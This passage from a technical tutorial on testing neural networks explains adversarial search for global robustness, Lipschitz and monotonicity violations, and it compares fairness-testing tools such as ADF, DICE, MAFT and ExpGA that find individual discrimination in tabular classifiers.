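Here μ sets the location, σ the spread and ξ the heaviness of the tail, with a limiting form for ξ = 0. After each block of candidates, the sampler refits these three numbers to the *k* largest losses found so far. Write *p* for the fitted density, *q* for the proposal density, *z* for the current pair and *z*\* for the best candidate. The sampler accepts the jump with probability

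$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\mathcal L(z^*))\;q(z\mid z^*)}{p(\mathcal L(z))\;q(z^*\mid z)}\right\}$$

The *q* terms correct for jumps that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. If they cancel, and the fitted density is 0.08 at the new loss and 0.20 at the old one, the sampler accepts the jump with probability 0.4.

This lets the sampler leave a local maximum either by proposing a candidate on the far side of a valley in the loss or by accepting a worse pair and climbing from there. But the fitted density peaks at a typical large loss and falls off above it, so the acceptance rule sometimes rejects an unusually good candidate. The published algorithm saves only the final pair from each round, so it's worth storing the best candidate separately.

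The formula also treats *z*\* as a single draw from *q*, but it is the best of 59 draws, so the chain is not guaranteed to converge to the fitted distribution, although the paper says it does. This doesn't matter for falsification, because a violating pair is a valid counterexample however the search found it.

### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Hu and colleagues tested both methods on classifiers for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They set ε to 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10. The "meaningless" class contained several thousand training images of noise. Each network had a naturally trained version and an adversarially trained version, which was also trained on images altered by 30-step local PGD.

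The global attacks started from 100 test images and, separately, from 100 noise images. The second input in each starting pair was a slightly noisy copy of the first. Each attack ran for 100 rounds, which gave 10,000 pairs per starting set. The local attacks used 10,000 different images of each kind. The table's last column shows for how many of the 100 starting pairs the sampler's final pair had a higher loss than global PGD's.

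| Network | Start | Local PGD success | Global PGD success | Global PGD average loss | Sampler average loss | Sampler ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, natural | test | 29.59% | 99.94% | 10.18 | 14.91 | 97 |
| MNIST, natural | noise | 49.44% | 100.00% | 6.58 | 12.67 | 100 |
| MNIST, adversarial | test | 3.88% | 99.50% | 8.61 | 9.91 | 80 |
| MNIST, adversarial | noise | 0.00% | 99.58% | 12.07 | 12.04 | 67 |
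| CIFAR-10, natural | test | 43.92% | 99.71% | 11.30 | 8.94 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, natural | noise | 0.00% | 98.33% | 6.70 | 7.18 | 73 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | test | 21.19% | 98.26% | 4.77 | 5.47 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | noise | 0.00% | 95.88% | 3.03 | 3.67 | 90 |

When local PGD started from test images, adversarial training cut its success rate to 3.88% on MNIST and 21.19% on CIFAR-10. Global PGD still succeeded in 99.50% and 98.26% of trials, respectively. The paper concludes that local adversarial training gives little or no defence against global attacks.

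The sampler usually found larger losses than global PGD. The exception was the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network when the search started from test images, where the sampler found the larger loss in only 12 cases. Against a version of the alternating method that takes a single large step per input, it did so in only 33. The paper notes the exception without explaining it. Perhaps plain gradient steps already reach high peaks there, and the sampler's mostly sideways jumps climb more slowly. Running both methods is worthwhile if there is enough computing time.

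### Why a success rate near 100% says little

The 10,000 pairs come from only 100 trajectories, and each round starts from the pair that the previous round produced. In the loan network, one trajectory that finds a single boundary in its fourth round scores 97%. A rate of 99.50% means 50 failed rounds, and 98.26% means 174. A trajectory that failed throughout would contribute 100 failures, so at least 99 of the 100 trajectories found a violation in each case. That is a strong result, but the sample is 100 trajectories rather than 10,000 independent pairs.

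The global attack can also search farther from the original image than local PGD, which stays within ε of it. In the global attack, *x*₂ can be up to 3ε away after the first round and can move up to 2ε farther in each later round, so five rounds are enough to turn a black MNIST pixel white. The global attack also uses 6,000 gradient steps per trajectory, compared with 30 for local PGD.

The noise rows show the effect of this freedom. On the natural CIFAR-10 network, local PGD found essentially no violations around 10,000 noise images, but global PGD started from 100 such images and found a violating pair in 98.33% of rounds by moving away from them.

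Every classifier with a decision boundary has pairs of close inputs on either side of it, so a search that is free to move its inputs only has to reach one such pair. Gradient methods do this easily. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) used plain gradient descent to find inputs for which MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 models scored every class at zero, so that all classes tied. *CLIP* (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021) shows a pair of clothing images that the network originally classified correctly with over 90% confidence. After a gradient search had moved both images, the network gave each one the other's class, with less than 30% confidence.

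*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) formalizes the claim that a network is fragile everywhere: every input in the domain has another input within ε that gets a different class. Successful local attacks on every sampled input would be evidence for this claim, though only for the sample. A success rate near 100% from a global attack is much weaker evidence, because the attack abandons inputs that are hard to attack and moves on to easier ones.

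The average losses are more informative and complicate the paper's conclusion. When global PGD started from test images, adversarial training lowered its average loss on CIFAR-10 from 11.30 to 4.77, although the success rate barely changed. If the loss is cross-entropy, the probability of the partner's class rose from about 1 in 80,000 to about 1 in 120. On MNIST, the loss fell only from 10.18 to 8.61 when the search started from test images, and it rose from 6.58 to 12.07 when the search started from noise images. So adversarial training seems to have helped on CIFAR-10, with mixed results on MNIST. The losses also show that many of these pairs do more than barely cross a decision boundary.

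Comparing losses between networks needs care because doubling all of a network's scores changes no decision but roughly doubles a large cross-entropy loss and exactly doubles the class confidence. It helps to report the network's usual confidence on test images next to its confidence at the violation.

A stricter test requires the network to be confident about both inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, count a pair as a violation only if both softmax confidences exceed a threshold. One of their networks recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor readings. With ε = 0.01, their verifier found a violating pair at a threshold of 0.6 and proved that none exists at 0.9, but it timed out at 0.7 and 0.8. These results are much more informative to a user than a success rate. A gradient search can look for the same kind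 of pair by assigning each input a different class and maximising the smaller of the two class confidences.

For a network that outputs a quantity, the natural measure is how much the output changes. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, ran PGD from every input in a dataset and kept the largest output change. For one output of an MNIST network with 5,824 hidden neurons, PGD found a change of 0.519 and their verifier proved that no change exceeds 1.521, so the true maximum lies between the two. One input in each pair is always a data point, which keeps the search from ending up in noise but also prevents it from covering the space between data points.

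Fukuda and colleagues compromise in their image benchmarks by letting both inputs vary, but only inside a small box around a seed image, between 2/256 and 12/256 in each direction. Neither the rate nor the worst case shows how often ordinary inputs have a violating neighbour. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead measures the probability of a violation over a distribution of inputs.

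### Lipschitz bounds

To search for a violation of a Lipschitz bound, maximise the ratio of the output change to the input change:

$$r(x,x')=\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The Lipschitz constant is the least upper bound of this ratio over all pairs, so the ratio for any pair is a lower bound on the constant. One pair with a ratio above *L* refutes the property.

Bungert and colleagues move both inputs by gradient ascent on *r* and multiply each step by the current ratio, so steep pairs move faster. They use the resulting pairs to penalise steepness during training. Their printed update has no clipping, so a search over a bounded domain has to add it. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) moves one input of each pair adversarially, on the hypothesis that random pairs have ratios far below the maximum.

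The loan network with *s* = 1 has slope 1 below *x* = 4.5 and slope 3 above. A pair at 4.0 and 4.2 has ratio 1, and small moves don't change that ratio, so the gradient is zero. A pair at 4.4 and 4.6 has scores of −1.1 and −0.7, which gives a ratio of 2. Following the gradient moves both inputs upwards, and the ratio reaches 3, the true constant, once both are above 4.5. This is a good reason to start with some pairs far apart, since they are more likely to span regions with different slopes.

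When two inputs are very close, rounding error can distort the ratio of output difference to input distance. If the inputs are 10⁻⁶ apart, an error of 10⁻⁷ in the output difference can change the ratio by 0.1. Requiring a minimum distance between the inputs prevents this.

The Lipschitz constant also equals the largest size of the gradient at any single point, so in principle a search can look for one input instead of a pair. But in a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear region, so its size gives the search no direction to follow. CLEVER, described in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), samples gradient sizes near an input and uses extreme value theory to estimate their maximum. This estimate doesn't come with a pair of inputs that attains it, so it can't serve as a counterexample. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that sampled lower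 bounds reflect the slope only at the chosen points.

### Monotonicity

For monotonicity, the search maximises the drop in output as the chosen feature rises. Any positive drop is a violation. Take two features between 0 and 1 and the function

$$f(a,b)=a+b-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

Starting from (0, 0), the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as either feature increases while the other stays at 0. But *f*(1, 0) = 1 and *f*(1, 1) = −1, so raising *b* from 0 to 1 when *a* is 1 lowers the output by 2. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) gives a real example, a network trained on the COMPAS data with a penalty meant to encourage monotonicity. Plots of single features looked monotonic, but a violating pair existed.

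A gradient search can fail here by shrinking the step between the two inputs to zero. For example, if it starts at (0.3, 0.2) and raises *b* to 0.5, the output rises by 0.3. Because the search is meant to find a drop, it then reduces the step until the two inputs coincide and their outputs are equal. If it first raises *b* to 1 instead, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which is already a violation that the search can enlarge. Trying the longest permitted step from each input avoids this failure and takes little computation.

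### Restarts, step size and vanishing gradients

Running more rounds from one starting pair is no substitute for trying more starting pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual reason for random restarts, which is that one failed attack is not evidence of robustness. PGD can stop well short of the worst case even when one input is fixed. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) used a nonlinear optimisation solver to find counterexamples and got markedly tighter bounds than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a global search, it makes sense to start some pairs at real data and others elsewhere in the domain, and to report the results separately, as Hu and colleagues did.

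They took 30 steps of size ε/10, so an input could travel 3ε, enough to cross the permitted region of width 2ε from any starting point. Much smaller steps waste time. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear within each region, so the slopes don't change between steps that stay inside one region. Much larger steps can jump over a narrow violation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work that made attacks more effective by adding momentum, which steadies the direction by carrying part of the previous step into the next.

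Another option is APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) still uses it as a baseline, with 50 steps and one restart.

Gradients can also vanish. With cross-entropy and two classes, a lead of 20 in the raw scores shrinks the gradient with respect to those scores to about two billionths of its maximum. Using only the sign of each gradient component restores the step size, unless rounding has made the component exactly zero. Optimizing the raw scores directly avoids the shrinkage, and one version of APGD maximizes a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if every score doubles.

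None of these helps in a flat region, for instance where every ReLU in a layer outputs 0, so the search has to jump or restart. *SMiLE* uses an optimisation solver instead of gradients to find the pair in this step. But the solver uses simpler bounds in place of most of the network, so the pair it finds may not violate the property in the actual network.

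## Searching for individual discrimination

For a bank or a court, the inputs are usually rows of a table, such as loan applications or case files. A tool can easily check one applicant by running the network on every value of the protected attribute, but choosing which applicants to try is hard. Features come in whole units or categories, so the smallest useful step is one unit, and a gradient mainly shows which way to step.

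Most search-based tools for tabular data work in two phases. A global phase starts from varied seeds and looks for a first violating pair near each one. A local phase then makes small changes to that pair's non-protected features to find more violations. Developers want many violations so they can retrain the network on them, although some violations usually remain after retraining. Papers on these tools report the number of discriminatory inputs, which are inputs for which changing only the protected attribute can change the network's decision.

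### From random to directed sampling

Themis, which Galhotra and colleagues published in 2017, draws every feature at random from its permitted values. It has no separate search phases and does not use the discriminatory inputs it finds to guide later draws. This can still be good enough when such inputs are common. On a census network that Zhang and colleagues tested, 3.14% of random inputs were discriminatory by sex, so Themis would need about 32 draws on average to find one.

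Aequitas (Udeshi et al., 2018) was the first tool with two phases. It samples inputs at random to find initial violations, then searches around each one. It keeps a running estimate of how likely a change to each non-protected feature is to produce another violation, and it more often changes the features that have produced violations before.

The weakness of Aequitas is that it uses the same estimates for every input, even though a change in savings may matter a lot for an applicant near the approval threshold and hardly at all for a millionaire. The shared estimates also lead it to generate many duplicates. ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) instead uses gradients computed for each input.

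### How ADF finds a first violation

ADF's global phase works like this:

1. Sort the dataset's records into clusters of similar people and take seeds from the clusters in turn.
2. Run the network on the seed *x* with every value of the protected attribute. If the decision changes, save the pair and go to the next seed.
3. Otherwise, choose as the partner *x′* the variant whose score differs most from that of *x*.
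4. Compute the gradient of the loss at both inputs. Move each non-protected feature by one unit if its two slopes have the same sign, and leave the other features alone.
5. Clip any value outside its permitted range and return to step 2, up to ten times.

Taking seeds from every cluster stops the most common kind of applicant from using them all up. If *g* and *g′* are the gradients at *x* and *x′*, step 4 moves feature *a* by

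$$d_a=\begin{cases}\mathrm{sign}(g_a) & \text{if } \mathrm{sign}(g_a)=\mathrm{sign}(g'_a)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Both inputs receive the same change.

Suppose a network approves an applicant whether the form says "woman" or "man". Raising the loss then makes approval less likely for both. With the made-up gradients below, one step lowers the savings band, raises the debt band and leaves the years in the job unchanged:

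| Feature | Value | Slope for the woman | Slope for the man | Move | New value | Chance in the local phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savings band | 6 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1 | 5 | 12.6% |
| Debt band | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +1 | 3 | 32.8% |
| Years in the job | 4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 4 | 54.6% |

ADF then runs the network on two versions of the new applicant, one of each sex. If the network refuses one and approves the other, the global phase has succeeded for this seed.

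Zhang and colleagues justify the sign rule by arguing that it can widen the difference between the two outputs. In the small loan network from earlier, the rule works even though it narrows that difference. From a seed at *x* = 8, where the network approves both applicants, ADF lowers *x* to 7, 6 and 5, and the gap between the scores shrinks from 7 to 1. At 5 the network refuses one applicant and approves the other. The rule works because it moves both applicants towards the decision boundary, and the one that starts closer crosses it first. Step 3 helps by choosing a partner at a very different distance from the boundary.

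If the two inputs are too close together, both can cross the decision boundary in the same step and leave no violation. Using both gradients seems to reduce this problem. On text classifiers, where the search swaps words, Zhang and colleagues found about 22% more violations using both gradients than with an ordinary attack that pushed one input across the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues define ADF's loss using the seed's true label in the dataset, which is a flaw. If the network misclassifies the seed, raising the loss moves the pair away from the boundary. In the loan network, a seed at 8 with the recorded label "refuse" would move to 10 and stay there. It is safer to use the class the network currently predicts.

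### How ADF finds more violations nearby

The local phase starts from a violating pair and tries to leave both decisions as they are. It therefore prefers features with little influence on the output. ADF picks feature *a* with probability

$$p_a=\frac{1/(|g_a|+|g'_a|)}{\sum_b 1/(|g_b|+|g'_b|)}$$

where the sum covers the non-protected features. It then moves the feature up or down by one unit at random, clips the result and checks whether the new input is discriminatory. The last column of the table shows these probabilities for a violating pair with the same gradients. The local phase would most often change the years in the job, the one feature that the global phase left alone. A feature with a slope of exactly zero at both inputs needs special handling, because the formula would divide by zero.

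Zhang and colleagues give an example from Census Income, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. One step of the global phase turned a record into a violation with respect to sex. The local phase then selected weekly working hours, which had a 0.61 probability of being selected, and lowered them from 41 to 40. The new record was also a violation.

### ADF's results depend on the budget

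The comparisons in this part and the next two date from before 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. They use small six-layer networks trained on public datasets. They also use different kinds of budgets, which changes the results considerably.

Zhang and colleagues tested ADF on Census Income, German Credit and Bank Marketing, which records whether customers took out a term deposit. They tested one protected attribute at a time, for six cases in total. To compare ADF with Aequitas, they gave each tool 1,000 global samples (600 for German Credit), plus 1,000 local samples for every violation it found in its global phase. On average, ADF found 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas. With sex as the protected attribute in the census data, ADF found 47,644 and Aequitas found 2,930.

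Most of that gap comes from the budget rule. In the census case, ADF's global phase found violations from 334 of 1,000 seeds, while Aequitas found 37 violations in 1,000 samples. ADF therefore received about nine times as many local samples. For each global-phase violation, ADF ended with about 143 discriminatory inputs and Aequitas with about 79, a ratio of only 1.8.

Even the global result looks better than it is, because ADF can check each seed up to ten times while random sampling checks each input once. If the 666 unsuccessful seeds ran to the limit, they used about 6,660 checks. At a rate of 3.14%, the same number of random draws would have found about 209 violations. So ADF's global phase found at most about 1.6 times as many violations per check as random sampling here, and computing gradients takes extra time. But ADF starts from real records, which keeps its violations closer to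 plausible people.

ADF was about twice as fast as Aequitas. It took 59 to 107 seconds to collect 1,000 discriminatory inputs in the six cases, while Aequitas took 129 to 191 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ADF with Symbolic Generation (SG), which approximates the network with decision trees and uses a solver to choose new inputs. In this comparison, each tool ran for 500 seconds. ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory inputs as SG on average, and for sex in the census data it found 4,164 while SG found 280. ADF found more because it was faster. In the census case it tested 22,977 different inputs and SG tested 1,482, but the share that were discriminatory was similar, at about 18% for ADF and 19% for SG.

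### Why the local phase inflates the count

In the census case, more than 99% of the discriminatory inputs that ADF found came from its local phase. A count like this is a poor measure of how widely a network discriminates.

The loan network has a single fault, at savings band 5. If the application form had three more fields with ten possible values each, and none of them affected the network's output, the same fault would appear in 1,000 different violating pairs. The local phase is good at finding such pairs because it favors features with small slopes, which barely affect the output.

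The local phase is also poor at finding new faults. It changes one feature by one unit at a time and, in the version that Wang and colleagues describe, undoes the change if it finds no violation. If the loan network had a second fault at savings band 9, a local search from band 5 would try band 6, find no violation and return to band 5. Only a new seed in the global phase could lead to the second fault.

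A tool can find ten times as many discriminatory pairs by running more local trials per seed, without testing any new kind of applicant. The extra pairs are still useful for retraining, where a developer wants many examples of the same fault.

### Better gradients and graded violations

ADF is slow, and its global phase can get stuck. EIDIG, a 2021 successor, addresses both problems. According to Wang and colleagues, EIDIG takes the gradient of the network's output instead of the loss, which shortens each backward pass. In the local phase, it uses the same probabilities for several trials, assuming that small steps hardly change them. Reusing the probabilities makes slightly more local trials fail, but each trial takes less time.

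In the global phase, EIDIG uses momentum, adding half of the accumulated gradient to the new gradient at each step. If a feature's gradient is 0.2 at the first step and −0.05 at the second, the accumulated gradient is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the feature keeps moving in the same direction. This helps the search get past small bumps in the output.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed NeuronFair to address vanishing gradients, which can stop ADF and EIDIG from generating anything. They also argue that small gradients produce very similar violations. NeuronFair changes the protected attribute across the dataset and measures how strongly each neuron reacts. It selects the layer that reacts most, then the "biased" neurons in that layer whose reaction exceeds a threshold. In one illustration, 21 of a layer's 64 neurons exceeded the threshold.

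NeuronFair then guides its search with a loss computed from these neurons instead of the final output. The gradient passes back through fewer layers, so it is less likely to vanish. To make the results more varied, NeuronFair regularly makes random changes to the combination of neurons in the loss.

ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair all treat violations as equally serious. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how many distinct outcomes one person could receive. Its tool, DICE, runs the network on every combination of protected values and groups the scores so that no two scores in a group differ by more than 0.025. Scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.30 and 0.62 would form three groups. The base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, about 1.6 bits in this example, measures how much protected information affects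 the result.

DICE's global phase tries to increase the number of groups. It takes two inputs from the largest group, finds the features whose slopes have the same sign for both, and changes those features to try to split the group. The number of groups can rise before any decision changes, so it gives the search useful feedback earlier than a yes-or-no check would. The local phase uses a general-purpose optimiser to push the groups further apart.

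In one hour on the census data, DICE raised the number of groups from about 14 to about 36, out of a possible 40. Only about six of its 230,593 test cases reached the highest number, so a developer can start with those worst cases. But having several groups does not always mean that the decision is discriminatory. For example, scores of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.80 form three groups even if the network approves all three applicants.

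Monjezi and colleagues gave Aequitas, ADF, NeuronFair and DICE 900 seconds each. They tested 21 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, from ten datasets, and averaged ten runs. Two of the cases show how much the ranking can vary:

| Tool | Census, sex: inputs found | Time to 1,000 | Bank, age: inputs found | Time to 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aequitas | 10,400 | 88.5 s | 11,000 | 115.0 s |
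| ADF | 18,200 | 52.1 s | 7,900 | 136.0 s |
| NeuronFair | 21,600 | 38.8 s | 9,200 | 107.3 s |
| DICE | 79,000 | 9.8 s | 47,400 | 25.0 s |

DICE found the most violations in all 21 cases, between 2.3 and 16 times as many as ADF. On average, 78% of DICE's local trials found a violation, compared with 33% of ADF's.

On the bank data, ADF found fewer discriminatory inputs than Aequitas. Zhang and colleagues, who capped samples instead of time, had found 41 times as many with ADF as with Aequitas on the same dataset. The two results aren't directly comparable because the networks and computers differed, but a reversal this large is a good reason to prefer comparisons with equal time.

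NeuronFair's advantage also shrinks when the methods run for the same amount of time. Zheng and colleagues reported that it found about 5.8 times as many violations as earlier methods on tabular data. In Monjezi and colleagues' tests, it found more than ADF in only 7 of the 21 cases and fewer in 12.

### Searching without access to the network's weights

All of these gradient methods need the network's weights, which a company may refuse to share with an outside auditor. MAFT, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, needs only the ability to submit inputs and read the output probabilities. It keeps EIDIG's two phases but estimates each slope by changing one feature and seeing how much the output changes:

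$$g_i \approx \frac{f(x + h\,e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here *h* is the size of the change and *eᵢ* is a list with a 1 for feature *i* and 0 everywhere else. For 12 features, MAFT needs 13 outputs, one for the original input and one for each changed input. It submits the changed inputs as one batch, which is much faster than submitting them one by one. An auditor who pays for each input still pays for all 13, or 26 when both members of a pair need a gradient.

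Wang and colleagues recommend *h* = 1 for features in whole units. Values of a millionth or less gave poor results because the output changed too little to be useful, and the success rate fell at *h* = 10. A change of one unit also matches the step that the search will take. In the loan network, the applicant with *x* = 4 and *s* = 1 has a score of −1.5 and a slope of 1, but the slope increases between 4 and 5, so the score at 5 is 0.5. The estimate with *h* = 1 correctly predicts this increase of 2, while the exact gradient would predict an increase of only 1.

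Wang and colleagues compared MAFT with Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, drawn from seven datasets. All the tools had the same limits of 1,000 seeds and 1,000 local trials for each violation found in the global phase, but no common time limit. MAFT found 8% more discriminatory inputs than ADF and 6% more than EIDIG, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant. MAFT found them 71% faster than ADF and 16% more slowly than EIDIG.

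MAFT found almost 15 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas, but 28% fewer per second. Wang and colleagues note that Aequitas's speed varied widely between cases. These results fit the earlier comparisons, in which Aequitas does badly when the budget is a number of samples and much better when it is a time limit.

### Using causal links between features

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) accounts for how protected and non-protected features depend on each other, which all these tools ignore. For example, age affects marital status, and the network may use the two together. The paper's framework, CausalFT, extends an existing tool rather than introducing a new search method.

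CausalFT first estimates from the training data which non-protected features the protected attribute directly affects, and selects the one with the strongest effect. For race in a law school dataset, this was the admission test score. During the search, CausalFT holds both the protected attribute and the selected feature fixed while it changes the other features. It also temporarily allows the two inputs in a pair to differ in both the protected attribute and the selected feature, so the search can start from a wider range of pairs.

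Some of the resulting pairs don't show individual discrimination, because they also differ in a non-protected feature. CausalFT tries to repair them by searching the test data for a real record that matches one of the inputs in everything except the protected attribute and receives a different decision. If it finds none, it discards the input.

The experiments paired CausalFT with six tools: ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair, SG, BREAM and the evolutionary tool ExpGA. They covered eight datasets and four kinds of model, including two neural networks. Every run, with or without CausalFT, produced 10,000 different samples, but the time allowed was not fixed. CausalFT added at most about 270 seconds.

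CausalFT improved the result in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, or 93%. This figure says less about individual discrimination than it seems to, because two thirds of the comparisons use measures of fairness between groups. The gains in individual discrimination were usually modest. With a five-layer network and sex as the protected attribute in the Adult census data, the number of discriminatory inputs among the 10,000 samples changed as follows:

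| Tool | Without CausalFT | With CausalFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADF | 2,720 | 2,840 |
| EIDIG | 3,080 | 3,010 |
| NeuronFair | 3,250 | 3,610 |
| SG | 2,260 | 2,480 |
| ExpGA | 2,670 | 2,490 |
| BREAM | 2,500 | 2,660 |

The average gain across the six tools is about 4%, but counting pairs makes it look much larger. In the same case, the average number of pairs rose from 2,615 to 4,314. After CausalFT had repaired or discarded the invalid pairs, about 4,140 remained, 58% more than the original 2,615. One input can belong to several pairs, so the extra pairs often contain an applicant the tool had already found.

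CausalFT's gain may not justify the extra time. ADF found its first 1,000 discriminatory inputs in 52 seconds in Monjezi and colleagues' census test, so spending 270 seconds on ordinary searching instead might find more than CausalFT adds. The two experiments used different networks and computers, and only a test that gives both methods equal time could show which finds more.

### Choosing a search for a particular network

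A tester with access to the weights can use exact gradients, and DICE has the best results when methods run for the same amount of time. MAFT is the natural choice for a tester who can see only probabilities. If the system returns only "approve" or "refuse", an estimated gradient is zero unless a single step changes the decision. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the decision as a probability of 0 or 1 but call this coarse. Random sampling followed by an Aequitas-style local search needs only decisions and is a sensible starting point.

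Each check takes more computation when there are several protected attributes. DICE's version of the census data has two sexes, five racial categories and nine age groups, which gives 90 combinations. Checking one person therefore takes 90 runs of the network, rather than the two needed for sex alone.

Changing one attribute at a time reduces the 90 runs to 14. The check in Zhang and colleagues' ADF paper works this way, although they give the number of combinations as the amount of computation it needs. Changing attributes singly can miss violations. Suppose a network refuses only older women. Starting from a young man, the check tries an older man and a young woman, and the network approves both. The violation appears only when both attributes change, a case that MAFT covers by trying every combination.

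Some combinations may describe people who can't exist, such as a married person below the legal age for marriage. Monjezi and colleagues warn that these combinations lead DICE to overestimate discrimination, and they suggest adding rules to exclude them.

The source of the seeds determines which people the search can reach. ADF starts from real records and moves each feature by at most ten units in the global phase, so it mostly tests people similar to those in the dataset. Random seeds cover the whole permitted domain but include many improbable people. Small datasets also run out of seeds. One heart disease dataset in MAFT's experiments had only 297 records, while the settings allowed 1,000 seeds. A tester can then add random seeds.

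How to divide time between the global and local phases depends on what the tester wants to know. The local phase is unnecessary if the aim is only to refute the property. In Monjezi and colleagues' tests, Aequitas took an average of 0.03 seconds to find its first violation, compared with 1.46 seconds for DICE, which uses its global phase to increase the number of groups. On networks with this many violations, random sampling finds one almost at once. Gradients should matter more when violations are rare, but Monjezi and colleagues hardly tested that.

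A tester who wants to know how widely a network discriminates should spend most of their time on new seeds. Wang and colleagues found that the search usually reached a violation near the seed, if there was one, in fewer than five steps, so it makes sense to give up on a seed early and try another. The share of seeds in each cluster that led to a violation then shows which kinds of applicant the discrimination affects.

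## Evolutionary and coverage-guided search

A search cannot always follow a gradient. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, returns the same output until a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A network can also be flat around a seed input, or its owner may keep the weights secret. An evolutionary search needs only a score to rank the candidates. A coverage-guided search instead records which parts of the model's behavior earlier inputs have exercised and looks for inputs that exercise new ones.

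### Evolving pairs

An evolutionary search, also called a genetic algorithm, works on a population of candidate pairs. A fitness function gives each pair a score that should rise as the pair gets closer to a violation. In each round, selection copies pairs into the next population, favouring the fitter ones. Crossover then exchanges some features between two pairs, and mutation makes small random changes. HyFair, a tool that combines a search with a verifier, uses simulated annealing, a related method that keeps one candidate at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one.

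Crossover can break the input relation. Suppose one pair is a woman and a man both in savings band 6, and another is a woman and a man both in band 2. If the program stores each pair as two complete records, crossover may swap the women's savings but not the men's. The first pair then compares a woman in band 2 with a man in band 6. If the network refuses her and approves him, the search reports discrimination, even though the difference in savings may fully explain the result.

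The program can prevent this by storing the shared features once, separately from the differences, so that exchanging savings changes both applicants. Exchanging protected values can still produce a pair with two women. The simplest fix is to set those values again after crossover. For global robustness, the program can store the centre *c* and the difference vector Δ. A child that takes each coordinate of Δ from one parent or the other still satisfies |Δᵢ| ≤ ε/2.

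Even with pairs stored this way, the search still needs the domain constraints to keep the applicants plausible. Without them, crossing a student with a pensioner can produce a 19-year-old with forty years of work experience.

### ExpGA

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduces ExpGA, which needs only the model's output probabilities. It chooses seeds with an explanation method. For tabular data this is LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input and ranks the features by their influence there. ExpGA keeps a record as a seed if the protected attribute ranks high enough. Fan and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each dataset so that about 20% of a sample of 100 records would qualify. On the census data, sex only had to rank among the top seven of 13 features.

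Each candidate in ExpGA's population is a single record *x*. To compute its fitness, ExpGA makes two copies, *x′* and *x″*, with opposite values of the protected attribute, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to one class ℓ:

$$\mathrm{fit}(x)=\big|P(\ell \mid x')-P(\ell \mid x'')\big|$$

ExpGA builds the pair in the same way when it checks for a violation, so crossover can't break the relation. It selects records with probability proportional to their fitness. On tabular data, it uses a crossover rate of 0.9 and mutates each non-protected feature with probability 0.05.

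This fitness is the score gap in probabilities. On the small loan network, it is highest in savings band 6, which is not a violation because the network approves both sexes there. In a population of eleven applicants, one in each savings band, selection picks band 6 in 39% of draws. It picks band 5, the only violation, in 28% of draws, so eleven draws include band 5 at least once with a probability of about 97%. A search that always kept the fittest candidate would lose the violation. Bands 0 to 4 have zero fitness, so they disappear at once. If the whole population came from those bands, the selection formula would divide by zero, and the program would have to choose at random.

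Fan and colleagues gave each tool one hour on a five-layer network and averaged 30 runs. Two of their six cases were:

| Tool | Census, sex: inputs tested | Discriminatory | Share | Bank, age: inputs tested | Discriminatory | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExpGA | 491,323 | 141,049 | 28.7% | 46,802 | 27,099 | 57.9% |
| ADF | 116,119 | 24,974 | 21.5% | 27,325 | 11,852 | 43.4% |
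| SG | 7,070 | 871 | 12.3% | 3,776 | 2,592 | 68.6% |
| Aequitas | 85,629 | 1,797 | 2.1% | 14,808 | 2,915 | 19.7% |

In the census case, ExpGA found 5.6 times as many discriminatory inputs as ADF, mostly because it was faster. It tested 4.2 times as many inputs, and its success rate was only a third higher.

The genetic algorithm seems to help. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with random exploration around the same seeds, the success rate never exceeded 6%, and each violation took about six times as long to find. That experiment replaced selection, crossover and mutation together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of crossover. ExpGA also worked on models that ADF can't handle. With sex as the protected attribute in the census data, it found 156,259 discriminatory inputs for a random forest and 145,226 for a support vector machine.

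Fan and colleagues added discriminatory inputs found by ExpGA, equal to 10% of the census data, and retrained the network. Of 1,000 inputs that had been discriminatory by sex, only 0.1% still were. But in a new ExpGA run, 11.1% of the tested inputs were discriminatory, so rechecking only the old pairs would have greatly overstated the improvement.

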